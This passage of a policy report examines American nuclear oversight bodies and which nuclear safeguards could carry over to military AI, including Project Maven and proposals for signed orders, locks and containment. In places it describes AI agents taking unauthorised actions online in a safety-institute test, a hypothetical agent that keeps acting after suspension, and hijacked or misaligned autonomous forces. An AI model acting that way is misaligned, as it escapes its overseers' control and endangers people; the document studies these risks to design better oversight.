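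The same act allowed the president to direct the commission to hand weapons over to the military. During the 1950s and 1960s, presidents used this power for almost the entire stockpile, and a weapon now spends most of its life in military custody. Civilian custody largely disappeared without a repeal by Congress because the act's exception was broad enough to cover nearly every weapon.

Congress had its own oversight body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the 1946 act also created and which had nine senators and nine representatives. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and, unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers. It therefore had both access to secrets and a way to stop a programme through legislation, a combination few later overseers of nuclear weapons have had.

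Both bodies ended in the 1970s, mainly because of civil nuclear power. The commission promoted the industry and also licensed its reactors, and critics argued that it could not do both jobs properly. Congress declared in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 that separating the two jobs was in the public interest. The act abolished the commission, effective January 1975, and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

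Critics made a similar complaint about the Joint Committee, which they thought had come to promote the programme it was supposed to check. Other committees also wanted a share of energy policy. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over legislation, and later that year Congress abolished it by law. Its responsibilities passed to several committees, with the armed services committees taking over oversight of the weapons. Both bodies were established by statute with no end date, and both lasted about 30 years, while the weapons laboratories continued under new management.

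No current body has the same combination of powers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent part of the Department of Energy, designs, builds and dismantles warheads. Congress created it in 1999 after security scandals at the laboratories, and shielded its staff from orders by other parts of the department. The Nuclear Weapons Council, created in 1986, matches what the Pentagon wants with what the NNSA can produce. Its members include the head of the NNSA, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the commander of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces. The council is mainly a management body, because its members coordinate work they are responsible for.

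The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board comes closer to outside oversight. Congress set it up in 1988, amid concern about safety and contamination at the weapons plants. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board can inspect the department's defence nuclear sites, hold hearings and demand documents. It makes recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. It cannot close a plant, and it has no authority over weapons in military custody or over NC3.

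The law also protects some of the evidence overseers depend on. Under a 2002 statute, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of STRATCOM assess the stockpile's condition every year. The secretaries of defense and energy must pass these assessments to the president unchanged. An engineer's warning can therefore reach the White House even if an official in between would prefer a different conclusion.

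Oversight of NC3 is more scattered. In its defence act for 2014, Congress created an oversight council whose members include senior officials responsible for parts of the system. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis tried to simplify the arrangement in 2018 by making STRATCOM the single operational commander for NC3. Hays, writing in 2026, still finds too many responsibilities split among different organisations.

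Congress has tried to compensate with recurring reports. By law the Pentagon must assess NC3's resistance to cyberattack every year, and the defence act for 2024 added an annual assessment of the budget. The Government Accountability Office audits costs and schedules from outside the Pentagon. Although the field is known for permanent institutions, Congress has also used a temporary review. The defence act for 2022 ordered a broader, independent "failsafe" review of what could cause an unauthorised launch.

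### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors runs the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. It does not control nuclear weapons, but people who admire strict nuclear management often cite it because one director both builds the technology and answers for its safety. The director is responsible for research, design, testing, crew training, maintenance and disposal.

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and led it for more than 30 years. When he left in 1982, President Reagan issued Executive Order 12344 to preserve the arrangement. It gives the director an eight-year term and a post in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The secretaries of the Navy and Energy can end the term early only if both agree. In 1984 Congress provided that the order would stay in force until a later law changed it, so a president could not revoke it alone.

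A director who expects to serve for eight years has a strong reason to avoid shortcuts that would cause trouble in the sixth year. The director can also order a repair without persuading another office to pay for it. The Navy reports that its reactor programme has never had a reactor accident, but outsiders have to rely heavily on the Navy's account because much of the technical information is secret.

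The arrangement still provides weak oversight. The law excludes Naval Reactors from the Safety Board's jurisdiction, so if a director misjudged a risk, few outsiders would have the authority and knowledge to object. The program's record is better evidence for long tenure and clear responsibility than for independent checking.

### Which parts are permanent?

The main organisations do well on the tests that concern their existence, and less well on the right to stop.

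| Body | Legal basis | End date | Protected money | Staff and leadership | Right to see and stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Weapons Council | Act of 1986 | None | No substantial budget of its own | Senior officials with other full-time posts | Sees members' programmes; settles plans, but is not an outsider |
| Safety Board | Act of 1988 | None | Its own appropriation | Members whom the energy secretary cannot dismiss | Can inspect and demand records; can only recommend |
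| NNSA | Act of 1999 | None | Its own accounts within the energy budget | An administrator whom the president can replace | Can halt its own work; is not an outsider |
| Naval Reactors | Executive order of 1982, which Congress made lasting in 1984 | None | Money from Navy and energy budgets | A director with an eight-year term | Can stop reactor operations; is not an outsider |

The safeguards have less legal protection than the organisations. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* (2020) describes itself as "neither authoritative nor directive" and refers readers to statutes, directives and orders for the binding rules. A Department of Defense manual bases its four surety standards on a departmental directive, and related internal rules cover reliability screening. On the civilian side, the Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2020) replaced one from 2015.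 The Department of Defense reissued its surety policy in December 2024.

In principle, the two departments could loosen much of this system without a vote in Congress. A defense secretary gave STRATCOM its leading role in NC3, and a successor could reverse that decision. Yet the basic surety requirements have survived many changes of administration. One likely reason is that the two departments share responsibility under a memorandum their secretaries signed in 1983, which makes it awkward for either to lower its standards alone. Another is that an accidental nuclear explosion would be so terrible that few officials have an interest in weaker rules.

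### Human control of nuclear use in 2026

Several nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but the promises remain mostly political. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a policy statement that a president can replace, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

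Attempts to go further have had limited success. Shanahan describes the agreement between Biden and Xi as nonbinding. He also says that a draft of the US-led Political Declaration on military AI included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Congress stated in the defence act for 2025 that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and referred to the need for positive human action in carrying out a launch decision. This is a statement of policy, so its effect depends on how the Pentagon applies it.

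Governments also disagree about what human control involves. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found broad support for human control but no clear definition of which actions must stay under human oversight. The final launch decision plainly must, but it is less clear whether a human must also interpret the warning data or choose which options the president sees.

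*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes the problem with automating every step from the sensors to a confident recommendation for the national leader. A human would still make the decision, but would have only the information the machine provided. The existing American system tries to avoid depending on one source by comparing two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar, before officers report an attack.

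Even that comparison can fail if the fault enters after the sensors. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer, which displayed an attack that wasn't happening. A realistic tape imitates all the signals of a real attack, so the article argues that an AI combining those signals would almost certainly have judged the attack real. Somebody had to look outside the computer's data to recognise that the alarm was false.

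General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions but keep the AI subordinate to human authority. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still describes human launch authority as a "broad political principle" that governments need to turn into operational safeguards. One such safeguard for the warning system might require an officer to contact the radar and satellite operators directly before anyone gives the president an AI's assessment.

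## Which nuclear safeguards would work for military AI?

A general who wants to misuse an ordinary army needs thousands of people to go along with it, whereas nuclear weapons give a few people overwhelming force. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that advanced AI could create the same problem in ordinary armies, and that nuclear safeguards could help to solve it. The essay makes the strongest case for borrowing those safeguards, but much of it concerns forces that don't exist yet, so it applies only partly to software such as Maven.

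### When nobody is left to refuse an order

Torges describes an army as a network of nodes. Each node is a person or machine that receives orders, breaks them into smaller ones and passes them down. An order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller instructions, such as to steer a ship to a certain point or prepare a landing craft. The network works because subordinates nearly always obey, but occasionally they question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. Subordinates therefore provide some resistance to a corrupted order from the top.

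Machines do not resist orders unless somebody designs them to. Automation starts at the front line, where "loyal wingman" programmes put a handful of drones under one crewed aircraft, replacing human pilots who might have hesitated. Next, a lead drone takes an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divides the work among a swarm. The human moves up a level of command, and in principle this can continue until one person commands a fully automated force. Anyone who seized that position would control the whole force.

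Torges considers three threats. A foreign adversary could hack a node that controls much of the force, an insider could use it to stage a coup, or the autonomous systems could make a catastrophic mistake or pursue aims of their own. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a mixture, in which a small group uses AI with strong hacking skills to seize other people's autonomous systems. The risk depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force, so it grows well before control is fully concentrated. Torges expects competition to keep reducing the number of nodes, since a country whose rival automates may feel forced to follow.

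AI already works in the middle of the network, but so far only as an adviser. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software produced battle plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and one operator said that experienced planners still had to finish the work. Since June 2026, a Pentagon system called Agent Network has turned intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, while people select the targets. Soldiers can still refuse because these tools do not command anyone, but a smaller staff has fewer people who might object.

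War may also push militaries to disperse command. Breaking Defense (2024) quoted an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", because drones and missiles find large headquarters easily. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* proposes placing AI agents under many human commanders. More commanders would mean more nodes, which Torges wants. But a dispersed force has to keep working when the enemy cuts its communications, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that autonomy is most useful in those conditions and that a human fail-safe is missing. Dispersal could therefore spread command among machines rather than people.

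The best-known reluctant subordinate was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel whose screen showed five American missiles approaching in 1983. As Luisa Rodriguez recounts in introducing an interview with the military analyst Paul Scharre, protocol required Petrov to report the attack, but he didn't because he reasoned that a real one would involve far more missiles. Petrov refused to pass a warning to his superiors, not an order to his subordinates, so software that summarises reports for commanders can remove the same protection without ever giving an order. One lucky judgment doesn't show how often such doubts help, and ignoring a real attack would have been a serious failure.

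### Integrity of command

Integrity of command means that a force acts only on genuine orders. Nuclear forces rely on sealed codes, encrypted messages and coded locks. For AI, Torges proposes cryptographic authentication and stronger protection for the systems that carry authority. Each order could have a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that any weapon can check. Banks and phone makers use digital signatures every day.

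Someone must decide who may give which orders before a weapon can check a signature, and cryptography cannot make that decision. The Cipher Brief's *America Is Buying an Army It Cannot Command* warns that Congress may fund Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, without naming the force that would operate it.

Locks need more adjustment because someone who steals an AI model may be able to copy it, remove the lock and run the copy elsewhere, while a thief who steals a warhead still has to defeat the lock inside it. It would be better to put the lock in the launcher or drone, which is harder to copy. An article from the Modern War Institute describes a similar safeguard, a software layer that treats another company's autonomous system as a black box and controls only its authority to act. Depending on the stakes and how reliable the inputs seem, the layer lets the system act, hands the decision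 to a human, pauses the action or aborts it. An overseer could test this layer without understanding the model behind it.

The nuclear rules on access would work for military AI with little change. Armed forces could require two qualified people to approve any change to a targeting model, its data or its permissions. These changes happen every few weeks or months, so the delay would be tolerable. Reliability screening could cover everyone who can make such changes, including the company's engineers.

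These safeguards don't help when a genuine order rests on false information. NTI (2025), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, interviewed 32 experts about AI and nuclear security. One concern from the interviews was that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient if new technology corrupts the information that person sees. An attacker who can alter the data doesn't need to forge an order, because false data can lead the commander to sign the wrong one. The problem also predates AI. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

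One answer is to authenticate information as well as orders. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) describes the false missile alarm of November 1979, when American aircraft took off before built-in checks exposed the error in under six minutes. It then describes a hypothetical modern version in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes a response. An officer then sees three consistent reports of an event that never happened. The article recommends labels that stay attached to data and show where it came from, expiring permissions for exercises, and trials in which testers plant such errors.

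These measures would catch a forged or misplaced report but not an outdated one. The entry that led to the strike on the school in Minab came from the official database, so a label showing its origin would have made it look more trustworthy. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from an AI policy think tank, recommends purchasing standards that cover reliability and ease of monitoring as well as security.

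Expiring permissions also raise the "always/never" problem of nuclear weapons, which must always work when ordered and never otherwise. If a drone loses its authority to fire after an hour without contact, a hijacked drone soon becomes harmless, but an enemy can disarm the whole force by jamming its radios. If the authority never expires, jamming can't disarm the drone, but it can stop commanders from recalling it. Shanahan writes that nuclear command and control must be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring. The United States spends billions on links that meet these requirements, but a cheap drone will not have such links. Commanders could set shorter limits for more destructive weapons and accept that jamming would sometimes stop them.

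Orders to stop need as much protection as orders to fire. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical operator who suspends a logistics system and sees a confirmation, while another software agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The article says defence programmes should prove, under stress, that they can withdraw authority from every such agent, with independent records to confirm it.

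The same article cites a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access, with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. The agents took unauthorised actions online in 10 of 122 runs. After noticing unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That was quick enough for a laboratory, but at the pace of the first day in Iran, about 40 strikes would have taken place in an hour.

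### Containment

Containment limits what somebody gains by capturing a node, on the assumption that somebody eventually will. Nuclear examples include dividing missiles among crews and giving a warhead's two safety switches different patterns. Torges's version for AI would limit how much of the force any one node can reach and avoid a single shared vulnerability.

An invented example shows why the second condition matters so much. Suppose one command node controls an entire automated force and has a 1 percent chance of being compromised each year. If the force is instead split equally among ten nodes, each with an independent 1 percent chance, an attacker who wants half the force must compromise at least five of them.

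Suppose each of ten nodes has an independent 1 percent chance of being lost. The chance of losing a particular five and keeping the others is 0.01 to the fifth power times 0.99 to the fifth power. There are 252 ways to choose five nodes out of ten, so the chance of losing half the force or more is 252 times that figure, plus the much smaller chances of losing six or more, or about 2.4 in 100 million. If all ten nodes run the same software, and it has a 0.5 percent yearly chance of containing a flaw that an attacker uses against all of them, the chance of losing half or more rises to about 0.5 percent.

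Adding a second software supplier would still leave the force at risk. If each supplier's model runs five nodes and has an independent 0.5 percent risk of a flaw, a flaw in either model is enough to lose half the force.

| Invented arrangement | Yearly chance of losing half the force or more |
|---|---|
| One node | 1% |
| Ten nodes, no shared flaw | 2.4 in 100 million |
| Ten nodes, one model | About 0.5% |
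| Ten nodes, two models with five nodes each | About 1% |
| Ten nodes, five models with two nodes each | About 1 in 60,000 |

The second supplier reduces the chance of losing the whole force from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage half the force could do.

Dividing the force among ten nodes has a drawback even if the nodes share no flaw. The chance of losing at least one node is 9.6 percent a year, and the average share of the force lost each year stays at 1 percent. Armed forces would suffer a partial loss about every ten years instead of a rare total loss, and a tenth of an army in hostile hands could still kill a great many people. The small losses would at least give an overseer something to investigate before a large one.

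The main practical objection is that armed forces choose common software because it costs less, simplifies training and lets units share data. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, reached 1.5 million users in six months. Even the proposal to put agents under many commanders relies partly on models that units run themselves, and if a hundred units ran copies of the same model, they would all have its flaws.

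Failures can spread across many sites in peacetime too. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon's freezer mystery holds a warning about military AI*, bases across the United States reported refrigeration failures from 26 August 2026, and every freezer in the shop at Fort Huachuca in Arizona went into defrost overnight. A flaw in shared software could look similar to outsiders, although so could separate faults that happened at the same time.

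Variety is possible because the Pentagon already buys from competitors. Sullivan reports that in 2025 its central AI office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. But separate contracts don't guarantee that the models will fail independently, since two models may run on the same cloud or accept the same login. Testers could try the same attacks on all the models and count how often they fail together, which would be more useful to an overseer than counting suppliers.

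### Soundness of command

Torges's third group of safeguards deals with orders that are genuine but wrong. They constrain top leaders, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

Nuclear safeguards are weakest at the top of the chain of command. In the United States, missile launches require two crews, and service members have to obey only lawful orders, but no second person has to agree with the president. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls this sole authority a single point of potential failure, though its concern is that the president could be assassinated, not that the president could give a bad order. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch in China. Torges is therefore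 asking for a stricter check on automated armies than these two countries place on their leaders' authority to launch nuclear weapons.

He attributes the gap to commanders' interest in keeping control of the force. They want integrity and containment because both protect that control. They often resist soundness because it limits their control, and usually nobody can introduce it without their agreement. The history of nuclear locks fits this explanation fairly well. Kennedy's locks took power away from local crews and allied troops but left the president's own power intact. Still, even a safeguard that suits the top commander can arrive slowly, as 35 years passed before the last missile submarines had coded devices.

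The Pentagon's recent conduct also supports Torges. In its AI strategy, quoted by Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, the Pentagon writes that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company had limited military use of its models. Less than 24 hours later, US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the start of the Iran campaign.

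Anthropic's limits were a kind of refusal from below, and the Pentagon treated them as a threat. It had a reasonable argument, since nobody elected the company's executives to decide what the armed forces may do. A limit set by Congress would avoid this problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. That requirement would apply whether or not a commander agreed to it.

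A second human approver would be as prone to automation bias as the first. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that a human veto comes far too late once an AI has proposed a specific strike. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes approving a thousand recommendations in a day as rubber-stamping. A second person looking at the same screen for the same few seconds would probably catch few additional errors.

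*The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The machine often stopped with error messages that meant little, and operators learned to press a key and carry on. They did the same when it really malfunctioned, and one operator gave a patient repeated overdoses. There were six accidents, three of them fatal. The operator's confirmation was supposed to guarantee safety, but operators had given it so often that it became a meaningless routine.

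Torges writes of several parties agreeing to commit the force, which need not mean approving every shot. A better arrangement would require two officials to agree before a commander releases a large part of an automated force, adds a new class of target or shortens the time for review. Like the use of a nuclear weapon, these decisions are rare enough that each could be given an hour's thought. The second official would need separate information and a career that does not depend on the first. In a sudden attack, commanders would still press for an exception.

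Refusals built into software raise harder problems. A program cannot protect a school recorded in its data as part of a naval base. Even if it approved every strike correctly, it could permit enormous harm overall, because under the law of war civilian deaths are weighed against military gain separately for each strike. Sullivan points out that software that finds more lawful targets increases the civilian harm the law allows. An enemy could also learn what triggers a refusal and imitate it. And a system with wide freedom to disobey a bad commander could also disobey a good one, so protection against a coup can increase the risk from misaligned AI.

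Narrow limits can avoid much of the need for software to interpret the law. For example, a drone could have a built-in ban on firing inside its own country without separate authorisation, which would hinder a coup. Other limits could cap the number of weapons in one attack or exclude every site on the no-strike list. These limits build in control at the design stage, as Santoro recommends in the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, but anyone who can update the software can also remove them. At least one of the two people who approve updates should therefore work outside the commander's chain of command.

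### Counting, updating and owning

Most objections to the nuclear comparison concern the technology. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked like the SS-25, which it allowed, so experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron signatures. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test that would reveal a harmful AI system before it does harm. Methods for interpreting neural networks are too immature to settle disputes between experts. A physical test also does not guarantee that an agreement will last. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

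A country can check its own software much more easily than a rival's. A national overseer could compute a digital fingerprint of each approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the software that units run. This would make copying manageable, but frequent updates are a bigger problem because a fingerprint identifies a version without showing how it behaves.

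Nuclear certification suits weapons that stay the same for years. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* cites a standard that requires rigorous verification and realistic operational testing for every system, from a simple algorithm to a complex neural network. If those tests took 60 days, the Pentagon could not meet its goal of adopting leading models within 30. An overseer could run a fixed set of tests on every update and hold full exercises only for large changes, but a small update can occasionally have large effects.

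No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a president can in principle consider each use personally. That is impossible when military AI is used in hundreds of strikes a day. But daily use lets investigators measure errors by sampling, whereas nuclear engineers can only calculate the odds of an accident. Oversight of military AI can therefore rely more on records, provided that the overseer can see them.

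The third difference is ownership. Plummer (2025), in *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can't Afford to Get Wrong*, notes that the US government monopolised the development and production of nuclear weapons but is a "taker" and not a "maker" of the leading AI models. A company can change a model, withdraw it or decline to show how it works, so an overseer would need contractual rights that nobody had to negotiate with a state weapons laboratory.

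Countries that buy from abroad also depend on the supplier's government. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that British politicians worry about a "kill switch" in American technology. A lock mainly reassures whoever controls it. Still, governments own the launchers, networks and classified data, so they can put locks on weapons without owning the models.

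Another difficulty, according to Plummer, is that the Pentagon has no settled definition of "trustworthy" AI. He expects engineers to stress technical security, operators to want reliable tools they are willing to use, and lawyers and policy staff to ask for explanations and human control. Nuclear surety began with a clearer goal, because everyone could agree that a bomb must never explode by accident, even when they disagreed about the cost of preventing it.

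Nuclear and AI errors also hurt different people. An accidental nuclear explosion would probably kill the weapon's owners first. Sullivan argues that the armed forces' AI errors mostly hurt others, including taxpayers when a project fails and civilians near the battlefield when a strike goes wrong. He adds that secrecy hides many of these errors from the courts and the public. This difference in who is harmed may be the most serious weakness in the comparison, because it affects whether anyone will want the safeguards, even where they would work.

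### What scholars take from the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Very little of this work concerns the command of armed forces, which makes Torges's essay unusual. The review left out works that mainly argue for extending existing agreements or laws to AI weapons or decision support.

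Hatz's central finding is that scholars often use the nuclear analogy for purposes other than copying an institution. Some borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Others look for warnings in cases such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve American dominance. Bold proposals from that period also encourage people to discuss bold ones now. The analogy still serves these purposes despite differences between the technologies, and finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI can be useful.

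Scholars disagree most about verification. Many doubt that inspectors could monitor software that changes quickly and leaves few physical traces. Baker thinks verification could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on AI chips and develop verification methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that such controls can fail to restrict a trained model once somebody releases it.

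A similar dispute concerns an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Supporters cite the IAEA's standards and inspections, while critics say that it has had trouble with enforcement and that there is no shared view of AI's risks. Scholars also differ on secrecy. Grace finds that early efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success, while Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage decisions and trust.

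Hatz found more optimism about domestic regulation, the area closest to military oversight. Several authors recommend a single outside body with technical expertise and a clear mandate. Another proposal comes from civil nuclear power, where operators must show that risks stay below a set limit before they may proceed. For targeting software, this would put the burden of proof on the office that wants to use it, so missing test results would count against fielding it. However, Hatz notes that nobody can know how nuclear history would have gone under different rules.

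Ding examined American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that simple ideas were easier to share than complex devices, which required trust because each side risked exposing its secrets. He applies this to a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks on nuclear weapons. A country could probably explain the principle behind such a lock to a rival, but helping the rival install one might reveal how the country's own forces work.

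### Naval Reactors as a model for speed

Some people have invoked nuclear institutions for nearly the opposite reason. In 2020 Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense who launched Project Maven, called for "a Naval Reactors-type model" for military AI. Breaking Defense reported that he feared China would overtake the United States, and that he wanted the Pentagon to pursue AI with the urgency Admiral Rickover had brought to nuclear propulsion.

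Work wanted to make the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, "the whip". It would have set technical standards, certified which programmes deserved a share of $7 billion in additional funding, and sometimes forced the armed services to buy AI they did not want. He admitted that all the services would fight the plan.

Work and Torges both favour strong institutions, but for different purposes. Work wanted an office with the power to make others adopt AI. It could improve safety through its standards, but it would face the same conflict the Atomic Energy Commission did between promoting a technology and regulating it. Torges wants safeguards that remain in force even when the person in command would rather not have them. A proposal for a "Rickover for AI" could mean either, and the quickest way to tell is to ask whether the director would be accountable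 for how much AI the armed forces use or for how often it fails.

### Which safeguards carry over

| Nuclear safeguard | Counterpart for military AI | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated launch orders | Signed orders that each weapon checks | Yes, once someone decides who may give which order |
| Two-person rule for access to a weapon | Two people to approve changes to a model, its data or its permissions | Yes |
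| Reliability screening | Screening of administrators and company engineers | Yes, for people; models need testing instead |
| Coded locks on warheads | Locks on launchers and drones | In altered form, because a thief can copy a model |
| Missiles divided among crews | A limit on the force each node commands | In altered form, with software that does not share flaws |
| Two crews' votes for a launch | A second approval for rare, large decisions | In altered form; approval of every strike becomes routine |
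| Duty to refuse unlawful orders | A few fixed limits, such as no firing at home | In altered form, because software judges legality badly |
| Certification of weapon, aircraft and crew | Tests of each version for stated uses | In altered form, because versions change so often |
| Calculated limits on accidents | Error rates from random samples of real use | In altered form, and with better evidence |
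| The president's decision on every use | None for daily strikes | No |
| Treaty inspectors who measure missiles | No reliable test of a rival's software | No |
| State monopoly on production | Contract rights to inspect and test | No; the contract is only a partial substitute |

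## What have temporary bodies achieved, and what did they leave undone?

A temporary body is a task force, commission, pilot or team set up for one job, either with an end date or for as long as the official who created it wants to keep it. Congress created most of the American nuclear bodies by law, but the Pentagon brought AI into its operations through small teams that one official could set up with a memo. Maven came out of such a team and is the main evidence that temporary bodies can manage military AI well.

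### The case for a small team

On 26 April 2017, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), the memo that founded the team. A cross-functional team draws people from several offices to do a job that no single office owns. The team was told to start with software that could pick out objects in drone video of the campaign against the Islamic State. Allen (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted six founding members and put the cost at about $70 million. In July the Department of Defense said the team was concentrating on 38 classes of objects. In early December its first algorithms reached analysts working on real missions.

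Defenders of such teams point first to this speed. In an ordinary defence purchase, one organisation defines what the system must do, another develops it, and others produce and deploy it, each finishing before the next begins. Allen argues that software bought this way often performs poorly and is out of date before anyone uses it. Maven's team labelled images, built computing clusters, trained algorithms and collected users' complaints at the same time. People had to label more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets. Analysts tried early versions of the software before those sets were complete, so the developers found out quickly if their approach was wrong.

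Direct access to a senior official also helped. The team reported to Work every month, and its first report was due five days after he signed the memo. That access mattered when Drew Cukor, who led the team, shifted money and technology from intelligence analysis to the artillery of the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco writes that the change came at the expense of the intelligence community's plans for the money. A committee of all the affected offices might well have rejected the change.

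A third argument concerns the Pentagon's trouble hiring talent. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* reports that new computer science PhDs with AI skills earn salaries of $300,000 to $500,000, and that a government recruit may wait more than a year for a security clearance. None of Maven's six founders was an AI expert, so they borrowed expertise from companies. At least 21 firms took part, and perhaps as many as 70. The main contractor could quickly add or drop firms, and company engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises.

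Borrowed experts can also leave. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. One military programme manager told CSIS that the government staff who knew enough to question industry were "pretty much all leaving to go work in industry". A body that builds AI can respond by hiring another company, but an overseer has a harder problem because it can't safely borrow experts from the firms it is supposed to check.

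The last argument for a temporary body is that it closes before it starts to exist for its own sake. The Atomic Energy Commission had almost 30 years to become attached to the industry it regulated, and a two-year team has much less opportunity. But Work's memo gave Maven no end date. It called for a more formal directive within three months and for further work across defence intelligence once the drone project succeeded. The team was temporary only in that Work or a successor could close it. By 2022, the project had a budget of $257 million a year, according to a former official quoted by CSIS.

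The memo did provide for oversight, mostly by officials close to the team. The under secretary for intelligence was to oversee the team, and one of the under secretary's directors was to run it. A steering group of senior officials from the Joint Staff, the armed services and the general counsel's office would also oversee the work. The Pentagon's director of operational testing received a copy of the memo, but it stated no role for that office.

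That was defensible in 2017. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous, and counting cars in drone video seemed to qualify. Allen warned at the time that the same video could help decide whether someone was a lawful target, and that the Pentagon would need new safeguards as it gave AI harder tasks. The team later used its freedom to change direction, which its admirers value, to move Maven into that kind of work.

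### How good is the evidence on the 20-person cell?

The most striking result in favour of small teams still comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, where about 20 people matched an Iraq-war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Probasco says the Iraq cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

The evidence for this result is thin. The result comes from exercises, and the paper neither cites a source for the comparison nor explains how performance was measured. Probasco's team interviewed many participants and watched one development exercise, in June 2023. The corps supplied data and access under a formal agreement, which made the research possible but also meant that the corps was helping to document its own success. CSIS later called the finding the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it was quoting Probasco and had no separate measurement.

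It's also unclear who should be counted. The 20 soldiers relied on company engineers and on algorithms that other people had trained. Maven employed 400 data labellers, working eight-hour shifts. Counting all the labellers would bring the cell to 420 people, about a fifth of the Iraq figure instead of a hundredth, but would overstate the labour behind the cell, because the labellers' work served every Maven user and a labelled image can train many models. The saving in labour is probably large, but "a hundred times fewer people" counts only those in the cell and leaves out much of the work they relied on.

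Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, praises exercises as a way to learn quickly but notes that their results may overstate readiness if they don't reproduce the stress and unpredictability of facing a real enemy. The corps did use live ammunition in some of its exercises. Soldiers also switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling, though this safeguard depended on their noticing the fault.

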